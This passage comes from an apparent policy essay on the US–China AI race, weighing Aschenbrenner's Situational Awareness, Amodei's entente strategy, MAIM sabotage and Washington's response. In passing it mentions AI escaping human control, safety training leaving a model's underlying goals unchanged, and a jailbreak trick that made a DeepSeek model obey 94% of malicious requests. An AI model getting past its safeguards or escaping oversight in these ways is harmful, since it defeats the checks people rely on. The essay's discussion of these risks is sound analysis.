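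Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters as much as people in this debate assume. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change work in nearly every industry. Ding argues that the gains go to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, whereas the usual account is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits. Spreading the technology takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

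He supports this with history. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the strongest economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms putting computers to use across far more of the economy. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier is a poor guide to which country will be stronger in 20 years. The United States may still win, but because of strengths such as its universities and its businesses' ability to adopt new tools.

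Aschenbrenner answered this kind of objection before Ding's book appeared: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research". Machine tools did not invent better machine tools, but an automated researcher could improve itself inside a few data centres while most of the economy carried on as before. He also expects the resulting systems to spread faster than earlier technologies. A company has to reorganise its work around a new tool, but it could take on a "drop-in remote worker" much as it would a new employee.

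This is a good reply to the claim that AI research must wait for the rest of the economy. It explains less well how superintelligence would quickly become military power, which also requires factories, materials, tests and soldiers who trust the equipment. Aschenbrenner accepts that robots might cause a few years of delay, because somebody has to train them, test them in the physical world and build the first ones. Ding's history is relevant to those years, but it would not apply if the first superintelligence could win by hacking alone. The disagreement is therefore over how much of a war can be fought with software.

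### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is one case of a country alone having a weapon far beyond anything its rival possessed. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so on 29 August 1949. That lead of just over four years was about twice the two years that Aschenbrenner calls healthy, and at least six times the American lead in AI in 2026.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not settle the rivalry with the Soviet Union. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, and Moscow refused. The monopoly had limited effect partly because it was weaker than it looked. The United States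 had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and some 50 two years later, too few to be sure of defeating a country that large. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war to use their advantage while they had it. A democracy may be unwilling to act on a technical lead, in which case the lead would not settle the contest.

Aschenbrenner draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits, as it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs. But that bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dates from 1968, when five countries had already tested nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it. The treaty shows that two rivals of comparable strength can agree to limit everyone else,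 though it is poor evidence that a country with a lead can make its main rival accept terms.

The comparison is imperfect, and its flaws do not all favor the same side of the argument. Automated researchers might design better automated researchers, so a lead in AI could grow, whereas the nuclear lead shrank. A company can also copy a finished model thousands of times in a day, while the United States needed years to build a few dozen weapons. Aschenbrenner prefers to compare superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, because it was about a thousand times more powerful than the first atomic bombs, but the American lead in hydrogen bombs was even shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design three years later.

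Another difference counts against him. Stalin had no nuclear weapons until 1949, whereas China had about 600 warheads by 2025 and could retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that threat by finding every submarine and mobile missile, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Even if it could, a president would have to order the strike without a rehearsal, knowing that one missed submarine could destroy several American cities.

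The other difference is physical. Dubach points out that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can control, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. Even the bomb's secrets leaked to Moscow, through the Manhattan Project physicist Klaus Fuchs, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. It came about four years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

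### Theft, construction and the state

Aschenbrenner expected China to repeat this. He wrote that laboratories protected their secrets so badly that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, and that somebody could explain the essential recipe for a model in a one-hour call. A thief who took the weights of an automated researcher would not need the recipe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run such a programme, went further and called all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, a claim outsiders can't easily verify.

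The period in which Aschenbrenner expected leaks ended in June 2026, and the publicly known copying has mostly not required spies. OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which did much the same, four months later. Aschenbrenner's prediction of this kind of model is one of his most impressive, but the speed of the Chinese response counts against his view that such a technique would give its inventor a long lead. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If so, tighter security for the weights would not have prevented it, because any customer can collect those answers.

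He was less accurate about construction. He thought power would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so he thought it could build more of them. Power did become a constraint in America, where Dubach reports waits of up to six years for large gas turbines. But Aschenbrenner also thought China could supply itself with ample computing power within a few years using its older chipmaking methods. In 2026 Huawei's output was a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad. China has kept up more by copying and using its chips well than by building on a larger scale.

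The final step, from these dangers to a government project, is more a prediction than a recommendation. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner calls his claim descriptive and says that literal nationalisation is unnecessary. He imagines laboratories "voluntarily" merging, Congress providing trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. His reasons are that no private company can resist a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chief executive should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. The second reason would apply even if the United States had no rival.

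*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AGI may come soon and matter greatly to military competition, but argues that a government takeover need not follow. Washington has often left important military technology to private contractors. Kannegieter worried about the effect of the prediction itself, because leaders who believe that a struggle for survival will end within a few years can justify almost anything, as leaders did during the Cold War. *America's Superintelligence Project* favours deeper government involvement but concedes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

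By May 2026 none of the large steps had happened, according to Dubach. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and the government had approved the sale of advanced chips to firms in the Gulf, where Aschenbrenner had warned against building. But defence contracts with AI companies had grown, and Aschenbrenner had written that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. His prediction is already close to true if a large contract counts as "the Project". It is still far from true if the Project requires one merged laboratory under government command, though the deadline he set is 2028.

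## The entente strategy and the objections to it

Altman argued that democracies should lead in AI, and Aschenbrenner argued that even a short lead could be decisive. Amodei proposed a plan for winning and using a lead, which he called an "entente strategy". "Entente", French for an understanding between countries, recalls the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is about the good that powerful AI could do, such as curing diseases and helping poor countries grow. He thinks the technology will tend to bring those benefits, but doubts that it will naturally favour democracy or peace. It should greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. His plan has six steps:

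1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and chipmaking machines.
2. It scales quickly, meaning that its companies train ever more powerful models.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and equipment.
4. It uses AI to gain clear military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
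6. Its worst adversaries, now isolated, conclude that they would do better to give up competing and take the same bargain.

Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition could turn it into a lasting one. He called the best result an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He described the plan as his current guess and said it would need extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance threats and rewards.

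Amodei wrote in a footnote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and that the paper set out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper with that title, so Amodei's essays are the main public account of the idea. RAND's later *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) described six possible strategies, and other RAND researchers have argued against racing for AGI at all. Amodei kept his connection with RAND, though, and in his essay of June 2026 he thanked Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022, for comments.

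### From a temporary lead to a coalition with rules

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, seemed to show that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted that the company had come close to American models in some respects and at lower cost, but argued that the controls now mattered more. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasoning that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

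If China could get millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both the US and China had powerful AI. He doubted that it would stay balanced. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces his prediction that China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses, and that its large industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world for at least a time. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as unsure whether that would last, though he thought AI that helped build better AI might make a temporary lead durable.

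Amodei's prediction about the bipolar world creates a problem for the entente strategy. If China's factories would let it win if both sides had equal AI, they would also offset part of an American lead. The coalition would need a lead large enough to outweigh Chinese industry, and Amodei had not said how large.

In May 2026 Anthropic suggested a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, an American laboratory releases a model that is a large step forward, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba supply cheap data centres across poorer countries. To bring about the better scenario, the company asked the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, restrict chipmaking equipment further, punish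 unauthorised distillation and promote exports of American AI.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month later in June, is closer to a proposal for an alliance, though it doesn't use the word "entente". He wrote that coalition members should share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic and medical benefits, use AI to defend one another, and cooperate if AI destroyed jobs. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards.

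Those standards are the biggest change, because Amodei now asks countries to limit their own use of AI, whereas in 2024 he asked them to support the coalition's strategy. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to bulk analysis of personal data that governments buy from companies. By his own account, American law still allows that analysis, so the United States does not yet meet the standards of the coalition it would lead.

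Strict terms would also keep out useful partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, concluded that reserving the most advanced AI for a small club of American allies would shut out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. India is a democracy, and the Emirates are the site of OpenAI's huge data centre. LawAI, a legal research institute, has proposed a similar bargain called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and use export controls to stop other countries undercutting them. Amodei's 2024 plan had no equivalent commitment to regulate members' own frontier AI, but his 2026 plan does.

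### What the compute figures rest on

Anthropic's case that a longer lead is achievable rests largely on estimates of chip supply. Using company roadmaps, it forecasts that Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. American export rules calculate this measure from how many operations a chip does per second and how many bits each one handles. It leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which both matter a great deal when thousands of chips train one model.

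The comparison also covers only two companies. Anthropic points out that it omits the chips Google and Amazon design. It also omits other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent.

The Huawei figures imply that Nvidia will make 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. Anthropic's other estimate, which it credits only to "one study", is that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The present ratio is therefore probably below 11. StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* (2026), a podcast summary, puts China's disadvantage at 10 to 12 times, but that figure is for chip production, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

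Anthropic does not explain how it gets from these ratios to a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner's growth rates allow a rough check. An elevenfold difference is about 1.04 orders of magnitude, so the time China would need to reach today's American level is

months = 12 × 1.04 ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year).

If Chinese developers gain half an order of magnitude a year from hardware and another half from better algorithms, they need about 12 months, or about 25 if they gain only from hardware. These figures match Anthropic's range, although the company may have reached it differently. The calculation assumes that both sides start with equally good algorithms and use the same share of their chips for training.

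The actual lead in 2026 is about six to eight months, which corresponds to a three- to fivefold difference in effective compute. Distillation, rented chips and Chinese developers' skill could all help explain why the difference is so much less than elevenfold.

Even a 24-month lead is shorter than the one in Amodei's most dramatic comparison. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War.

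A lead of any size would produce the result Amodei wants only if several other claims are true, all of which critics have disputed. The coalition must be able to control the AI it builds. China must be a serious enough competitor to justify the hurry, and the coalition must be able to keep chips from China. Beijing must also let the lead grow without attacking, and eventually prefer the coalition's offer to continued competition.

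### Controlling what the race produces

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, replied to Amodei within a week in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argued that the entente strategy would start a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either finishes, because AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to control it. He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI, and thought that if the West did this, China would too, and both would neglect safety.

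Amodei and Tegmark agree that AI could escape human control but disagree about how likely that is. Tegmark thinks researchers are highly unlikely to solve the problem in time if companies keep scaling. He argues that most safety work trains models not to say harmful things, which may leave their underlying goals unchanged. Much of this is his judgement after years of research in the field, and he doesn't quantify the risk.

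A simple calculation shows how much depends on that number. Suppose that a race carries a probability *p* of losing control of AI, whoever wins. If the United States holds back, there is a probability *r* that China does as well. If China races anyway and wins with its AI under control, the result is a fraction *a* as bad as losing control. Racing then has an expected cost of *p*, while holding back costs (1 − *r*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*). Holding back is better if

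*r* > 1 − *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

A commenter on Tegmark's post put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 25%. At 25%, and with a Chinese victory half as bad as losing control, holding back makes sense only if China is at least 60% likely to do the same. If the risk is 90%, the threshold falls to about 5%. Someone as pessimistic as Tegmark should therefore hold back even if they doubt that Beijing will, while someone with Amodei's estimate needs good reason to expect cooperation. The calculation assumes that the United States would win, that it would use its victory well, and that racing would not make AI harder to control, all of which strengthen the case for racing.

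Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific purposes. Each country would set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could not build or sell AGI until they could show, with numbers, that they could control it. Once the United States and China had such rules, both would want other countries to adopt them. The plan would require little trust at the start. But a government that expects AGI to bring military dominance might apply the rules to its companies and exempt a secret project of its own.

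Anthropic argues that a long lead would make AI safer, because a close race gives companies reason to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also says Chinese developers do less about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. CAISI found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

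These are good reasons to worry about a Chinese victory, but a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other. OpenAI would put Anthropic under the same pressure even if every Chinese laboratory were two years behind. In his June essay, Amodei partly addresses this by proposing compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. His aims for the coalition no longer include scaling quickly.

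### Whether China is racing for AGI

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, sees little evidence that China's leaders share Silicon Valley's belief that AGI is close. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that she thinks a few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are betting on ever larger models, but that the Communist Party does not seem convinced. She suggested that the autocracies keenest on AGI might be the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the United States has approved data centres with hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips.

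If Toner is right, the United States has less reason to hurry, and hurrying might lead Beijing to compete for something it had not been pursuing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues, much as Ding does, that the competition will be less a sprint to invent AGI than a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Anthropic gives this view some support when it says that Beijing's AI+ programme concentrates on putting AI into industry and government.

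Anthropic replies that China could be dangerous without building AGI first. The company says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that wider use of slightly weaker AI could outweigh an American lead in models. This is a strong argument for keeping advanced chips from China, because running AI for millions of users also takes chips, but a weaker one for scaling quickly. If China's advantage is in using AI, the United States could reduce it by using its own AI more, and building better models would not help much.

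China's plans could also change quickly. Its leaders might take AGI seriously after a single striking American success, and Chinese laboratories are close enough to the frontier for such a change to matter. Uncertainty about Beijing's future aims is therefore the best reason to prepare now.

### Keeping the chips out

Anthropic itself provides much of the evidence that China can get around the limits on its access to advanced chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which makes servers, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Anthropic published its paper, American law controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

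Loopholes like these can be closed. A harder problem is that the coalition depends on a US government that may not want to close them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Some critics argue that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that China still cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". He had an interest in buying them, but his remark still suggests that the controls have some effect.

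Whether the controls do enough depends on how easily rivals can copy the leader's advances. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others think catching up will become slower and more expensive. The entente strategy needs the second group to be right. If Chinese companies can reproduce an advance within months using a fraction of the chips, the controls will raise their costs and delay them a little, but the coalition will never get far enough ahead to set terms.

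### Sabotage before the lead is won

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to stay ahead of China, and all three still wanted the United States to compete and to keep advanced chips away from dangerous users. But they argued that an attempt to monopolise superintelligence would provoke attacks before it succeeded.

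They argue that a state has little to lose by acting early if it expects an opponent's AI to leave it defenceless. It could first spy on the opponent and secretly corrupt its training runs, then use cyberattacks to shut down its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could safely try for dominance. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

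The original entente faced a similar danger. In 1914 German generals argued for fighting soon, because Russia's rearmament, due for completion in 1917, would make a later war much harder to win. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the outbreak of war. By contrast, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

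Sabotage may also be harder than Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest. Satellites can identify a nuclear reactor, but they cannot show what a data centre is training or how close the result is to superintelligence. Companies can also spread the work over several sites and keep copies of a finished model. An attack on American soil would risk war with a nuclear power, so Beijing might wait for certainty and act too late. This uncertainty makes deterrence less reliable, and it also makes it more likely that a government will mistakenly attack a project that was not close to superintelligence.

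The entente strategy therefore becomes harder to carry out as the democracies' lead grows. A lead of a few months might not provoke Beijing to attack, but it would not make Beijing stop competing either. A lead large enough to force China to accept terms would also give it the strongest reason to strike first. Amodei's June proposals for shared cyberdefences would reduce the damage from an attack without removing the motive for one. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, with more resilient AI systems and better defences against enemy AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

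### Trusting the offer

In the final step of the entente strategy, the democratic coalition would ask China to stop competing in return for the benefits of AI. China would have to give up its best means of enforcing the bargain before it had received most of the benefits. With overwhelming military superiority, the coalition could later change the terms. An American company can also cut off customers overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models found in June 2026.

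Amodei's wider aims make the offer harder for China's leaders to accept. In the same 2024 essay, he hoped that democracies would use AI to win an information war and provide services that autocracies could not block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped overthrow the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, to advise them on resisting repressive governments. Those hopes are reasonable for someone who wants people in autocracies to be free, but China's leaders would be accepting a technology that Amodei hopes will weaken regimes like theirs. The phrase "eternal 1991" also recalls the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power.

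Atoms for Peace, Amodei's precedent for the carrot, had mixed results too. Under the programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. A coalition that shared powerful AI generously would risk arming future rivals, but if it kept control of the technology, recipients would have less reason to rely on it.

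A defender of the strategy can reply that Beijing does not have to trust the coalition if enough other countries do. In June Amodei wrote that ideally the whole world would join, but that even if it did not, the coalition would put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. This goal is more realistic than persuading China's leaders to give up, but it means a long rivalry in which the dangers of racing and sabotage would continue.

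Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has proposed a US–China deal that relies on verification. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, both countries would ban rapid automated AI research and publish what their frontier training centres were doing. To discourage cheating, each could control kill switches on computing equipment that the other built after the deal, and destroy that equipment if the deal broke down. The plan would allow companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, so the United States would have to give up the long lead that the entente strategy is designed to win.

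## How Washington received Situational Awareness

According to an October 2025 profile in Fortune, Aschenbrenner wanted *Situational Awareness* to alert American leaders to AI as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" of 1946 had alerted them to the Soviet Union. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, had senior officers read the telegram, and in 1947 the State Department put Kennan in charge of policy planning. Nobody has published comparable evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence. People who say he changed minds in Washington usually mean that officials read him, that someone famous praised him or that policy writers cited him, none of which shows that any official acted differently.

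### Readers, admirers and citations

Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around as eagerly as a classified intelligence assessment, but it didn't name any of them. Its reporter had talked to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues, investors and Silicon Valley insiders, some of them anonymously, and these sources know more about the essays' readers in Silicon Valley than in the military. The claim is still believable, because Lawfare ran Kannegieter's long rebuttal within two months, which suggests that people in security policy had noticed the essays.

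Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that when he read the essays he sensed that "some general or national security person" would see them and demand action. He was guessing how officials would react.

The best-known praise came from Ivanka Trump, who recommended the essays on social media in September 2024. She had advised her father in his first term but took no job in his second. Her post probably led people around the Trump campaign to read Aschenbrenner, but it isn't evidence that Donald Trump read the essays or agreed with them.

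The prominent citations of *Situational Awareness* come from people who write about policy. *America's Superintelligence Project*, for example, says that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner. A senator quoting the essays in a hearing, or an agency relying on them in a strategy, would be better evidence of their influence in Washington, though officials also cite texts to support what they have already decided.

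The best evidence that the essays influenced Washington would be an official saying that they had changed his or her mind. Ben Buchanan, Biden's top adviser on AI, is the obvious person to ask, because he has said publicly that extremely capable AI is close. The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025 for a podcast episode called *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. But Buchanan had co-written a book on AI and geopolitics in 2022 and had worked on the subject in the White House for years, so he did not need Aschenbrenner to convince him that it mattered. An AI governance expert told Fortune anonymously that the essays repackaged what was already "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Officials who talked to the labs could have heard the same ideas there.

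Most of Washington seems to have paid little attention. After talking to scores of chief executives and officials, Axios co-founders VandeHei and Allen wrote that a few experts in government were alarmed about AI but most of Congress was unconcerned.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The most likely case of officials acting on the essays is a recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published, the commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The recommendation appeared in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its annual report. The commissioners wanted long contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX rating",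 its highest purchasing priority, so that its orders for chips, transformers and other supplies would be filled first.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, thought the passage looked like an insertion. He wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that as far as he could tell neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" appeared anywhere else in nearly 800 pages. The wording was also odd, as the version he read said AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds", where the chapter has "surpass". He guessed that some of the authors were floating the idea to see how the public reacted.

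The late insertion could have come from the essays. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024), which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about a decisive lead.

However, Kuiken has given his own account of why he proposed it. He told Axios (2025) that when he "put this idea on the table" he asked his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on American intelligence agencies for a warning. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was still making the same case in May 2025, now using DeepSeek as his example.

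The proposal's details don't match the essays very well either. Aschenbrenner stressed security against spies, but neither of the two actions the commissioners listed concerns it. Kuiken compared the project to Apollo, in which the government paid companies to do the work, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined merged laboratories at a secret site. The commission defines AGI as AI that would beat the best human minds at every task, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

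The idea had plenty of other sources. The economist Samuel Hammond proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023. Kuiken had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, who invited AI company leaders to private forums that autumn. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, called in June 2024 for a new Manhattan Project on military AI, and one of his advisers, Jacob Helberg, was a member of the commission. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Trump's allies had drafted an order to start several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The commissioners say the chapter draws on a hearing from February 2024, before the essays existed, and on consultations with experts. Aschenbrenner could have been one of those experts, or Kuiken could have read him and forgotten. The essays may therefore have influenced the recommendation, but the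 documented influence is Kuiken's own worries. The commission's drafts and correspondence might settle the question if someone produced them.

### A takeover that has not come

Congress did not create the programme, but the defence bill it passed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. Some people who wanted the United States to compete hard with China also disliked the plan. Eric Schmidt argued against a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in March 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's list of press coverage.

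Aschenbrenner had predicted a much larger government role than the commission proposed. In Situational Awareness he wrote that the government would seem to be asleep, as it had before the Second World War and Covid, and then move all at once after a couple more leaps in AI as big as those of 2023. One way or another, it would end up "at the helm". DeepSeek's R1 gave Washington a shock of roughly this kind in January 2025. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls, but he didn't suggest taking over the laboratories.

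On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. A columnist in Maine's Sun Journal called the mission a Manhattan Project for American dominance in AI and AGI. The comparison is misleading, because Trump told the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, where researchers can train AI models and use them to speed up work in fields such as fusion and materials.

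| | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before China | AGI before China | Faster scientific research |
| Who does the work | Merged laboratories under government direction | Companies under federal contract | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | Trillions of dollars from Congress | Funding from Congress, no amount given | What Congress gives the Energy Department |

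The leading companies are still separate. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models was a more forceful use of state power than the Genesis Mission, but the Commerce Department issued it under ordinary export law and did not need to own or run anything. Aschenbrenner assumed that officials who took AI seriously would want to build it themselves. They may find it cheaper to let companies build it and then decide who can use it.

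### Securitisation and the self-fulfilling race

Aschenbrenner calls his account of the government project descriptive. His critics think it could help bring the project about, and they explain how using "securitisation", a political science theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described in a 1998 book. In this theory, someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, usually the state. If the people who matter accept this, they will also accept measures they would normally reject, and the usual arguments about cost and rights lose their force.

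The size of a danger doesn't decide whether a government takes new powers to deal with it. After terrorists killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, Congress passed sweeping surveillance powers within seven weeks. Road accidents killed about 42,000 Americans that year, but Congress passed no comparable powers over drivers.

*Situational Awareness* fits the theory closely. It warns that the free world will be in danger if China builds superintelligence first or steals it, and it proposes a state project that nobody would consider for an ordinary technology. Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control of AI, but he puts national security and American leadership first. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had dealt with dangers to all of humanity, from atomic weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail when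 each treated the danger mainly as a matter of its own security.

The charge that the essays are self-fulfilling assumes that American leaders come to believe the first country to build AGI will dominate, and so spend heavily and cut China off from chips. Chinese leaders would then conclude that Washington wants to dominate them and start a crash programme of their own, which Americans would take as proof that they were right. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, anonymously accused Aschenbrenner of promoting a race that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson raised a narrower worry on the record, telling Fortune that even if Aschenbrenner doesn't want acceleration at all costs, "his essay will be used by people who do".

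Something like this has happened before. In the 1960 election John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The Soviet Union turned out to have only about four launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States had more than a thousand by 1967, and the Soviet Union caught up soon afterwards. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

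The best reply to the charge is that the rivalry and the chip controls both predate the essays. In 2022 Jake Sullivan gathered officials from across the government to work through how an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars, military conflict and possibly the arrival of AGI, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. So the idea of racing to AGI had reached the White House before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI.

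China also seems to respond more to products than to essays. In May 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat China's best Go player. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that Chinese commentators call the defeat a "Sputnik moment". China's national AI plan followed two months later. ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry again in 2022. If Beijing does start a crash programme, a startling American model is a likelier cause than Situational Awareness. In that case the essays would not have started the race, although they could still have made American officials less willing to negotiate a way out of it.

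Evidence from Beijing would help most. The critics would have a strong case if Chinese planning documents made AGI a national goal and cited American statements as the reason, especially if money then moved from spreading AI through industry to training ever larger models. A similar change soon after a new model came out would support the reply to the critics. In Washington, the useful evidence would be a measure that officials had rejected before June 2024 and then adopted, citing Aschenbrenner's reasons.

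So far there is little sign of the Chinese race to AGI that Situational Awareness predicted. Helberg told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024), but the commission's own chapter describes Chinese plans to put AI into industry and the armed forces. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts on its panels warned against calling the competition a simple or symmetric race, since China still put more weight on spreading AI. They also feared that the two governments could misread each other and start a race that neither had planned.

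### Aschenbrenner's fund

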